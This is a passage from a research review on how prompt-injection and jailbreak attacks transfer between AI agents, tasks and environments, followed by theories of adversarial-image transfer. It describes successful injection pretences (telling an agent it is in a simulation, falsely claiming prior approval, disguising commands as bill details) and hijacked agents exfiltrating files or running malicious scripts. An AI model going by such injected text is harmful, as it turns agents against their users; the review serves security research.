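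The Arena's ranking of models also changed with the attacks. Contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than any other model, but in the rerun of winning texts, Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini. The machine-optimised strings in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* worked far better on other Qwen models than on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is even harder to explain with a single scale of weakness, because the Qwen models would have to be much weaker than Gemini against the strings but not against people. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the two studies used different versions of Qwen and Gemini.

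Jailbreak research has tested this more directly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the harmful requests that are hardest to get one model to answer are mostly the hardest for other models too, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 for one model with a different kind of defence.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten responses to each. For every pair of models, they checked how well a prompt's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. This measure avoids the main problem with transfer rates because it does not automatically rise when more prompts succeed on the target overall. The predictions were always good when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts,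 but varied from good to poor when the representations differed. If a single scale of prompt strength and model weakness explained the overlap, there would be no reason for similarity to matter, so these results point to weaknesses that some models share and others lack.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether a single scale could describe the differences between models, using responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The data ruled out the Rasch model on all eight. One underlying scale explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities, and three scales explained 77%. The benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, so these figures don't apply to injection. But if a single scale fails for refusing harmful requests, it probably doesn't work perfectly for resisting injected instructions either.

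Differences in strength can therefore explain most of the overlap in TRAP. The evidence that models share particular weaknesses comes mainly from the cases those differences don't explain.

### Copied, selected and lucky attacks

The Arena's numbers are harder to interpret than TRAP's because they leave out the attacks that failed on every model, and a proper chance level can't be calculated without those. The competition's own success rates are not a suitable baseline for the transfer rates either, because they include every abandoned draft. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many claims about which system is safer rest on such apples-to-oranges comparisons.

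The attacks are also less varied than one would expect from their number. The 50 busiest of the 464 contestants produced about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical texts that worked across scenarios and models, and in four of the groups every text came from a single person. The 63 texts in the largest group tell the agent that it is inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If one person's template beats several models, the collection can include it as a separate attack on each. Each copy then transfers to the other models, so one discovery is counted many times. TRAP avoids this problem by fixing its injections in advance.

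Luck has the opposite effect on the numbers. Many Arena attacks failed when rerun on the model they had hijacked (those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time), which lowers the maximum possible value of every transfer rate in the matrix.

TRAP ran its full set once, so it has the same problem to an unknown degree. On a sample of 120 tasks, three runs gave overall success rates within three percentage points of one another. Individual results can still change between runs when the overall rate is steady. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked on one calendar injection in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another. Random changes like this pull the measured overlap towards chance, so if anything, the 71 shared pairs understate how much the vulnerabilities of GPT-5 and R1 overlap.

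### Agents too clumsy to hijack

In TRAP, attacks that succeeded against LLaMA 4 Maverick transferred to other models at rates of 57% to 78%, similar to the 56% to 84% for Claude, a robust model. LLaMA is an exception because its low attack success rate may partly reflect limited ability. Claude completed almost four times as many of the harmless tasks. Korgul and colleagues link high transfer to the robustness of the source model, but LLaMA's results suggest that the source only needs to be hard to hijack, even if the reason is incompetence. An agent that often gets lost may fall only for the injections that are easiest to reach and follow, which would also work on most other agents.

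A click is about the least an attacker can ask for, so an agent's incompetence should distort results more when the attack takes several steps. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on copies of GitLab and Reddit, recording separately whether agents began the attacker's task and whether they finished it. Depending on the agent, they began it in 16% to 86% of cases but finished it in at most 17%. Two of the agents both finished it in 2.4% of cases, although one began it in 51% and the other in 33%.

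*WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". The same text could compromise a more capable successor to such an agent, even if the successor were no more likely to follow injected instructions.

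## How well do attacks carry over to new tasks, tools and environments?

An attack written for one environment often works in others that run the same model, though usually at a lower rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, describes an early test. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, then tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. Each attempt tested one attack on one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts and the strongest new one in 81%.

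The testers then tried the new attacks in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, which have different tasks, data and tools. The attacks worked there too. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the environment they target.

The jump from 11% to 81% is mostly because the testers designed the new attacks for this version of Claude. The move between environments is a better test of transfer, but it was a fairly small change, since the model and AgentDojo's way of calling tools and planting text in their results stayed the same. Moving from an email assistant to an agent that operates a screen would change much more.

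Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate was 57% for a single try and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Agents often downloaded and ran a malicious script, but they were much less likely to complete a long task that involved emailing out the user's largest files, deleting them and sending a ransom note. An attack that carries over to a new environment for simple goals may therefore fail there for complicated ones.

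### The same test on newer models

In 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* ran a similar test with machine-written attacks. The researchers optimised universal injections on 18 pairings of tasks from the workspace, banking and Slack environments, and held out the travel environment for the final test. Against the small Qwen3-4B, the best injections were almost as effective in travel. Against GPT-5, they worked at least as well on new pairings from the first three environments as on the original 18, but never succeeded in travel.

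The zero is less surprising than it looks, because GPT-5 resisted about 95% of these attacks overall. Travel may also be a hard environment for any attacker. On Qwen3-4B, a bare, unoptimised instruction worked about a quarter of the time in Slack and a fifth in banking, but almost never in travel or the workspace.

The content of the attacks suggests a further reason. According to the study, the demands for obedience that hijacked Qwen work the same way whether the agent is booking a flight or managing a bank account. The attacks that hijacked GPT-5 were disguised as part of its work, for example as payment details in a bill the user had asked about, which only make sense to an agent handling a bill.

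If this explanation is right, an attack can transfer well to other models but poorly to other environments. A convincing fake bill, for example, might hijack nearly every model that reads bills but be useless against a coding agent. The Arena's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on many other models, but the researchers reran each one in the scenario it was written for.

### One pretence in many settings

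Some pretences work in very different settings. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues converted each of the Arena's winning attacks into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then grouped attacks that were nearly identical by this measure and kept the groups that had succeeded in at least three scenarios.

| Pretence | Texts | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is inside a simulation that has its own controls | 63 | 21 | 9 |
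| A formal document replaces the agent's usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| A prominently formatted set of rules takes priority | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| The agent is running in a special ethical mode | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless content, such as a job application, leads into commands | 19 | 3 | 9 |

Dziemian and colleagues think the simulation pretence succeeds because models treat the supposed control panel as a privileged source of instructions.

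These groups show how widely a pretence can work, but not how reliably. Each of the 63 texts in the largest group beat one model in one scenario. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, so the group shows success in at most a third of them. It also leaves out failed attempts that used the same pretence. The five groups together contain 117 texts, under 5% of those the researchers compared, so most successful attacks had no near-copy that succeeded across several scenarios.

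A second competition produced a larger share of reusable attacks. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran it in March and April 2026 on AgentBeats, a platform for testing agents against each other, and describe it in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Contestants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all using the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. They practised on ten scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others, in which the defender played roles such as expense reviewer, code reviewer or smart-home assistant. Each battle lasted up to ten rounds, and the attacker could see how its earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each round. Attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 scored battles, or 20%.

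The same researchers sorted 1,433 of the winning attacks by type in *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a blog post for their employer, the cloud company Lambda. They found that 664 of these attacks (46%) used one of four kinds of pretence. Each kind succeeded in several scenarios, and together they succeeded in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One kind, falsely claiming that somebody had already approved the request, worked on an agent that checks expenses and on one that reorders industrial supplies.

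The result is more modest than the post's title. Of the ten types of attack the researchers found, the other six each won mostly in a single scenario. The post also doesn't explain how they separated the types, and broader types would automatically cover more scenarios. The scenarios resembled one another, because in each the defender read some text and filled in a structured answer. An expense reviewer and a stock controller built this way have more in common than an email assistant and a coding agent.

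The contest gave one hint that general methods carry over better than specialised ones. Two teams moved at least 13 places in the rankings between the practice scenarios and the final ones. The team that fell had sorted the practice scenarios into types and built a specialised attack for each, while the team that rose had relied on general techniques and chosen among them as a battle went on. Two teams are far too few to settle the matter, but we would expect this result if some pretences carry over to new scenarios and the details around them do not.

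### The best technique changes with the setting

An attack strategy that can work on almost any kind of agent may still be a poor choice for most of them. Dziemian and colleagues ranked their 27 attack strategies by success rate, separately for agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. Only one strategy, combining a harmful command with a harmless one, ranked in the top three for all three kinds of agent.

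Unrelated rankings would overlap about as much. Two top-three lists drawn at random from 27 strategies share a third of an entry on average, so the three possible pairs of lists should have about one shared entry in total. By this measure, knowing which strategies work best on a tool-calling agent does not help predict which work best on a coding agent.

That conclusion is too strong, because top-three lists are a crude measure. The three best strategies over the whole competition succeeded in 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0% of attempts. With gaps that small, differences in the contestants' skill could reorder a list even if each strategy worked equally well in every setting. Comparing all 27 success rates would be more informative. Some of the difference between settings is surely real, since a trick that depends on a command line won't work against an agent without one. Dziemian and colleagues attribute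 the small overlap to differences in what the attacker wants the agent to do.

AgentBeats shows more clearly how much the setting matters, because the organisers kept the model and the attacking program the same and ran one attacker against one defender 50 times in every scenario. The attacker won more than 70% of battles in seven scenarios and fewer than 20% in nine, including three where it never won. A success rate measured in one of these scenarios would therefore have been a poor guide to the rate in another. The spread among real applications may be different, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development to separate strong attackers and defenders from weak ones.

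### Attackers that write for each case

An attacking model can avoid part of this problem by reading each new case and writing a text to suit it. Yin and colleagues trained their attackers only on tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark that involve GitHub, the site where programmers share code. They tested the attackers on AgentDyn's shopping and daily-life tasks and on all four AgentDojo environments. The table gives the percentage of single generated texts that succeeded when each attacker faced the model it had trained against.

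| Environment | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (used in training) | 75.7 | 29.2 |
| Daily life | 74.4 | 17.9 |
| Shopping | 47.8 | 7.9 |
| AgentDojo workspace | 32.6 | 3.4 |
| AgentDojo banking | 52.6 | 5.5 |
| AgentDojo travel | 36.1 | 8.1 |
| AgentDojo Slack | 82.3 | 57.1 |

A standard fixed injection and an untrained attacker both scored zero against these two models throughout AgentDojo, so the trained attackers had learned something that applies beyond GitHub. Most of their success rates were still lower outside the training environment, though the GitHub figures are somewhat inflated because they include cases the attackers trained on.

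The exception is Slack, where both attackers did better than in the environment they had trained in. A different research group, using a different method to attack Qwen3-4B, also found Slack the easiest environment to attack. Some environments are evidently easier to attack in general, so how well an attack seems to transfer can depend on how weak the new environment is.

Moving from GitHub to shopping seems to have weakened the attacks about equally on both models, even though their success rate fell by about a third on Luna and almost three quarters on Terra, the more resistant model. Low rates shrink proportionally more than high ones when a task gets harder. The Rasch formula predicts success from the gap between an attack's strength and a model's resistance. In this formula, the drop on Luna corresponds to a loss of 1.2 units of strength. The same loss on Terra would lower the rate from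 29% to about 11%, not far above the 8% that Yin and colleagues measured. This is only a rough check, because each rate averages over easy and hard cases.

Changing both the model and the environment lowers attack success more than changing either one alone. The attacker trained against Terra succeeded with 48.2% of its texts on GPT-6-Luna in GitHub tasks, but with only 2.4% in shopping tasks.

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that learns by keeping written notes on strategies. It built up these notes using about half of the Arena's scenarios and 20 AgentDojo cases, then had around ten tries at each new case. It hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 of the 21 remaining Arena scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9. In 30 new AgentDojo cases, it hijacked them in 26, 16 and 12 respectively. The samples are small, and the new cases came from the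 same two benchmarks, so they test transfer to new tasks more than to new kinds of environment.

The notes record which user tasks and attackers' tasks each strategy suits, and where it has failed. Wang and colleagues argue that prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in a basic way, because an injection has to suit both the attacker's goal and the user's task, while a jailbreak mainly has to suit the harmful request.

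### Fitting the interface and the task

Small features of a page can matter as much as the pretence. In TRAP, the web-agent benchmark, Korgul and colleagues counted 735 hijackings through buttons and 213 through links, or about 3.5 times as many through buttons. Each task came with either a button or a link, so differences between the tasks could have caused part of this gap. The researchers therefore ran 35 injections in both forms on a single Gmail task, twice on each of three models. Buttons worked about seven times as often as links on this task. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were each hijacked in 46% of runs with a button and 6% with a link, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was hijacked in 66% and 9%.

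The injection's location mattered just as much. On TRAP's copy of LinkedIn, the user asked the agent to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. Across three open models, injections in the "About" section of the candidate's profile succeeded 52% of the time. The rate was 29% for a recommendation on the profile, 9% for one of the candidate's posts and 4% for a random post. When the user told the agent to look in the "About" section, the success rate rose to 59% there and fell everywhere else. How often the same injection succeeds can thus depend on whether the user's task leads the agent to it.

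Korgul and colleagues also tested whether injections work better when they mention the user's task. For two tasks, they changed at most a fifth of each injection, replacing general phrases with ones that named what the user was looking for. Hijackings rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on the calendar site (5.6 times as many) and from 14 to 35 on the food-delivery site (2.5 times as many).

These multiples come from low starting points. The untailored injections succeeded in 3% and 7% of runs on these tasks, compared with 25% across the whole benchmark, although Korgul and colleagues call the two tasks the most vulnerable. The effect of tailoring also varied by model. On the calendar task, DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 9% to 43%, while GPT-5 went from one hijacking in 35 runs to two. On the food-delivery task, GPT-5 resisted both versions every time, and R1 was hijacked slightly less often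 by the tailored one. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. The experiment does show that a few words about the user's task can make some agents much easier to hijack, even when the pretence stays the same.

Attackers can also use trial and error to find an attack that works. Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which each model attacked itself and the other two. First attempts succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time, but within 15 rounds attackers won 8% to 17% of battles, depending on the defender. To check whether this came from learning or just from repetition, the researchers hid the earlier rounds from some attackers in three of the scenarios. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers that could see the earlier rounds won 13 of 36.

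The resulting attacks were each closely fitted to one model. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 winning sequences of messages in the same scenarios, 67% of replays on the original model succeeded, compared with only 12% of those on the other two. As in the Arena, attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

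In the AgentBeats contest, about 9% of the winning attacks in Lambda's analysis had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes differing by a single word. Lambda attributes the different outcomes entirely to the changed word. But chance could explain some of these pairs, since a third of the replayed attacks failed against the same model they had succeeded against before.

Attackers have less need to know other local details, because the agent already has them. Its input contains the list of tools, the format for calling them and often the names of the relevant files or contacts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* suggests that this is partly why one injection can work in several environments. The attacker only has to get the model to pursue a goal, and the model works out which tool to call. The user's request is harder to know in advance, but attackers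 can often guess it because, as Korgul and colleagues point out, people give agents nearly identical jobs, such as summarising email or drafting messages.

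## Why do adversarial images transfer between image classifiers?

The main explanations for transfer come from research on image classifiers, where researchers observed the same problem about a decade before AI agents became common. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An adversarial image is a picture that someone altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category.

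Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made an adversarial image from every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The changes had to be specific. Digits under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while digits with a much fainter, calculated change were always misclassified.

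The calculated changes also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. At the smallest size that fooled the network they were made for, the changes fooled other networks only 5% to 26% of the time. Magnified changes worked much more often, and in this small test, sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design. Two networks with different designs but the same training digits had error rates of 98% and 96% when each was tested on images altered to fool the other. For two networks with the same design but no training digits in common, the rates were 43% and 27%, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same strength.

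Researchers still study the effect, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews and benchmarks their work.

### Many small changes that add up

The first explanation came a year later, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. With *n* pixels and an average weight of size *m*, the shifts all push the score the same way:

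change in score = ε × m × n

If a digit image has 784 pixels, the average weight is 0.5 and each pixel shifts by 0.01, the score moves by 3.9, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005. Larger images have more pixels, so an even smaller shift per pixel is enough to move the score as far.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers to have the same weakness. If so, adversarial images fill broad regions, because any change that points roughly the right way will work. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial images might instead lie in tiny, scattered pockets, which would make transfer very surprising. With broad regions, adversarial images transfer if separately trained networks learn roughly the same weights, as we would expect when they learn the same task.

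Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits on a deep network and showing them to two simpler classifiers. When both the deep network and a linear classifier got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake. In another test, they combined the outputs of twelve networks. An attack made on one network gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, almost as high as the 91.1% from an attack made on all twelve.

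In these experiments, attacks already transferred better in one direction than the other. The researchers made one network more resistant to attack through adversarial training, which means including adversarial images with their correct labels in the training data. Images made to fool the adversarially trained network also fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, but attacks in the other direction succeeded only 19.6% of the time.

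This looks like the pattern in the Arena, and again, much of it reflects how vulnerable each target was. Direct attacks fooled the ordinary network 89.4% of the time and the toughened one 17.9%. Attacks transferred from the ordinary network to the toughened one therefore worked about as often as direct attacks on the toughened one, while attacks transferred the other way worked less than half as often as direct attacks on the ordinary one.

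### Overlapping regions and nearby boundaries

A classifier in effect divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each category. The border between two regions is called a decision boundary, and an adversarial image lies just on the wrong side of one. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many different ways there are to cross such a boundary.

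The researchers looked for changes to an image that were at right angles to one another, so that none was a blend of the others. For one digit-reading network, they found an average of about 44 such changes per image that fooled it, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random blends of the changes fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was smaller between two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images. Only about two of the roughly 15 changes found for the first also fooled the second, though random blends still fooled the second 63% of the time.

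Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. Starting from a digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first. Their attacks moved the image by 5, far enough to cross both. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, still much too small to stop these attacks. Boundaries were also close together in random directions, and between models as different as a neural network and logistic regression, a simple linear method.

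If this account is right, an attack that barely fools the source should often fail on other models. Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* They made adversarial images very close to one network's boundary and showed them to 100 other networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The images fooled these networks only 8% of the time on handwritten digits and 36% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories.

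Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular image will fool an unseen model, and that transfer is therefore a minor threat when a single failure would seriously harm the attacker. The first claim is convincing for images near the decision boundary, but less so for larger changes such as Tramèr's. An attacker who can tolerate failures also doesn't need to predict each result.

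The same adversarial digits also fooled random forests 74% of the time, even though random forests classify by combining many decision trees and work nothing like the source network. A fragile target can evidently be easier to fool than a near-copy of the source.

### Useful but fragile features

One of Tramèr's experiments suggests that separately trained models put their boundaries in nearly the same places because of the data, which would help explain transfer. The researchers shifted each handwritten 3 towards the average 7 and each 7 towards the average 3, without using a source model. Accuracy at telling 3s from 7s fell from over 98% to between 39% and 51% for three types of model, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

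Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea furthest. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it helps predict the label.
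- It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

Some features are useful without being robust. They could be faint patterns in the pixels that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't prevent it from using them. Because the patterns are in the data, separately trained classifiers are likely to learn similar ones, and an attack that reverses a pattern can fool every classifier that relies on it.

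To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For example, they would slightly alter a photograph of a dog so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still clearly see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

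The new classifier did far better than guessing, which suggests that the adversarial changes contained useful information about real cats and weren't just meaningless glitches of the first classifier.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
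| Altered, with each category always relabelled as the same other one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is stronger evidence, despite its lower figures. With random labels, the alterations might add faint traces of visible cat features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a classifier can gain a little accuracy from these traces. With a fixed swap, all the dogs might be labeled "cat", so a classifier that relied on visible features would learn to call real dogs cats. It could score well on normal photographs only by using the fragile patterns.

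The evidence that these patterns cause transfer is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50's adversarial images more often fooled the designs that learned more from those altered images. But five designs make a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the features they learn. Ilyas and colleagues also point to adversarial images by Preetum Nakkiran that don't transfer, and networks trained on those images don't learn to classify well. This supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it also shows that some adversarial images exploit something other than useful features.

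### A case where transfer fails

If transfer depends on shared features, it should disappear when two models learn different features. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case by training a linear classifier and a quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s. The quadratic classifier could also use products of pairs of pixels. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them.

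The researchers then added a marker to two central pixels in every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The sign of their product therefore identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear classifier can't compute a product, so it must still use the digit's shape.

Both classifiers remained easy to fool. The usual faint changes fooled the linear one, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other classifier, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

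The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set behaves this way. But it disproves the claim that attacks must transfer between any two accurate but vulnerable models.

### Two gradients and an angle

Demontis, Melis and colleagues approached the question with calculus. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), they start from a classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss records how quickly it rises as each pixel changes. An attacker with access to the source model moves the image along the source's gradient, since that direction raises the source's loss fastest. For a small change, the effect on the target is approximately:

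increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × cos θ × ‖g‖

Here ε is the size of the change, θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, and ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.6. Model A is sensitive, with a gradient of length 10, and model B is less so, with a gradient of length 2. An attack made on B raises A's loss by 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3. An attack made on A raises B's loss by 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6. If either model gives a wrong answer once its loss rises by 0.8, attacks transfer from B to A but not from A to B. A direct attack on B would still work, because the cosine would be 1 and B's loss would rise by 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.

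Demontis and colleagues also consider how much the source model's loss would vary if the model had been trained on a different sample of the same data, which the formula leaves out. An attack on a highly variable source may exploit a local peak in the loss that no other model has.

They tested these ideas on handwritten digits and on software that detects malicious Android apps, using several types of model. The better the gradients of two models aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to the effect of a direct one. Among models of the same type, simpler ones had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better, and attacks built using them generally transferred better.

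*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) gives stronger evidence because it changed gradient alignment instead of just measuring it. It trained networks so that their gradients pointed in less similar directions, and far fewer attacks transferred between them.

The formula treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate for small changes or very smooth models but can fail badly otherwise. Gradient lengths also can't be compared between different types of model. In the digit experiments, a logistic classifier had the largest gradient but was not the easiest to fool.

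### If similarity is mutual, why isn't transfer?

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) objects to explanations based on similar boundaries, because similarity is symmetric but attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. On photographs that all the tested networks classified correctly, attacks made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while attacks made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time.

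The objection shows that similarity isn't the whole explanation, but not that it is irrelevant. In the formula, the angle between the gradients is the same in both directions but the target's sensitivity is not, so transfer can be stronger one way than the other. Nested boundaries, like the nested successes in TRAP, can produce the same asymmetry, because a change that crosses the farther of two boundaries has already crossed the nearer one. Katzir and Elovici add that transfer depends on where the target's boundary lies around each image, which an overall measure of similarity can't capture.

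Differences in sensitivity alone can't account for Wu's results, however. DenseNet-121 was not especially hard to fool, since attacks made on a third network, ResNet-18, succeeded against it 49.2% of the time. Attacks made on VGG-13 transferred poorly, except to its close relative VGG-16, where they worked about 91% of the time. The formula can fit these results if VGG-13 is both very sensitive and badly aligned with the other designs. Another possible cause is that VGG-13 has a jagged loss, which Wu and colleagues found makes a source's attacks transfer less well. We can't tell from their success rates which explanation is right.

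*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* found that transfer remains asymmetric even between two networks with the same architecture, training settings and performance. A simple adjustment to training made transfer symmetric, which suggests that the asymmetry comes from how sensitive each network happens to become.

### Slightly robust sources

Most of these experiments count any wrong answer as a success. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, such as making a classifier call a dog a teapot, and these attacks transfer much less often. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that the robustness of the source classifier makes a large difference to how well targeted attacks transfer.

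Researchers made targeted attacks on versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training and tried them on other networks. Two of those networks, ViT and CLIP, are transformers, a very different design from ResNet-50. CLIP was also trained on images paired with captions instead of category labels.

| Target | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source | More robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
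| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Some robustness in the source network helped against every target, but the best amount varied. Against ordinary convolutional targets such as VGG16, attacks worked best when the source was slightly robust and became less successful as its robustness increased further. Attacks made on ordinary networks did not transfer at all to targets that had undergone strong adversarial training, but success against these targets rose substantially as the source became more robust.

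Springer and colleagues explain this by the patterns that networks rely on. In their account, an ordinary network uses many fragile patterns, some of which other networks don't share. A little adversarial training removes the most fragile ones and leaves those that other networks also use. Too much also removes patterns that ordinary networks still depend on, so attacks built on the trained network no longer alter them.

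To check this, the researchers altered one picture until the source's representation of it (its pattern of internal activity) closely matched that of an unrelated picture. They then measured how similar the target's representations of the two pictures were, on a scale where 1 means the patterns point in exactly the same direction. For VGG16, the similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a slightly robust one and 0.33 with the most robust one.

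These results seem to conflict with the simplest version of Ilyas's account, because they suggest that two ordinary networks may share few features. The accounts are compatible if a few very fragile shared features are enough for an attack to transfer, a possibility Springer and colleagues consider.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same peak in terms closer to Demontis's. Adversarial training makes a network's loss smoother, which helps its attacks transfer, but it also turns the network's gradients away from those of ordinary networks, which makes transfer harder. The first effect is larger with a little adversarial training, but the second overtakes it as the training increases. Zhang and colleagues also report results that contradict several earlier conclusions, including the idea that networks which perform better on new images make better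 sources of attacks. Researchers have no settled theory of transfer, even for image classifiers.

### Predictions for other models

The four accounts overlap, and much of the evidence fits more than one of them. Still, each leads to predictions that researchers can test on models that don't process images.

| Account | Prediction for other kinds of model |
|---|---|
| Overlapping regions and nearby boundaries (Tramèr and colleagues) | Attacks that succeed by a wide margin transfer more often than attacks that barely succeed. |
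| Useful but fragile features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Models that learned from similar data have similar weaknesses, even if their designs differ. Attacks exploit cues that help the models in ordinary use. |
| Gradient alignment and sensitivity (Demontis and colleagues) | Attacks transfer best between models that respond to the same changes, and more easily to a sensitive target than to a resistant one. |
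| Slightly robust sources (Springer and colleagues) | Attacks made on moderately robust models transfer more widely than attacks made on weak ones. If the source is too robust, they transfer less well to ordinary models. |

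## Do the explanations from image classifiers hold for language models?

Each explanation partly holds for language models, but mostly for jailbreaks. Researchers have rarely tested any of them on injections into agents, and some of the evidence from agents goes against them.

An attacker can change a pixel in an image by as little as they like, but can change text only by whole tokens, and swapping a single word can alter its meaning. Formulas that assume tiny changes therefore apply only loosely to language models.

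### Do similar models share weaknesses?

If attacks transfer because models have learned similar things, they should transfer best between models that process ordinary text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this for jailbreaks, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. This made 380 ordered pairs of source and target models. The 10,329 inputs combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak.

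They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that safety training would not affect the result. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. They then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists ÷ neighbours on either list

If two models' lists of 100 neighbours share 50 prompts, the lists contain 150 different prompts in total and the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Lists drawn at random would score about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a score above 0.5.

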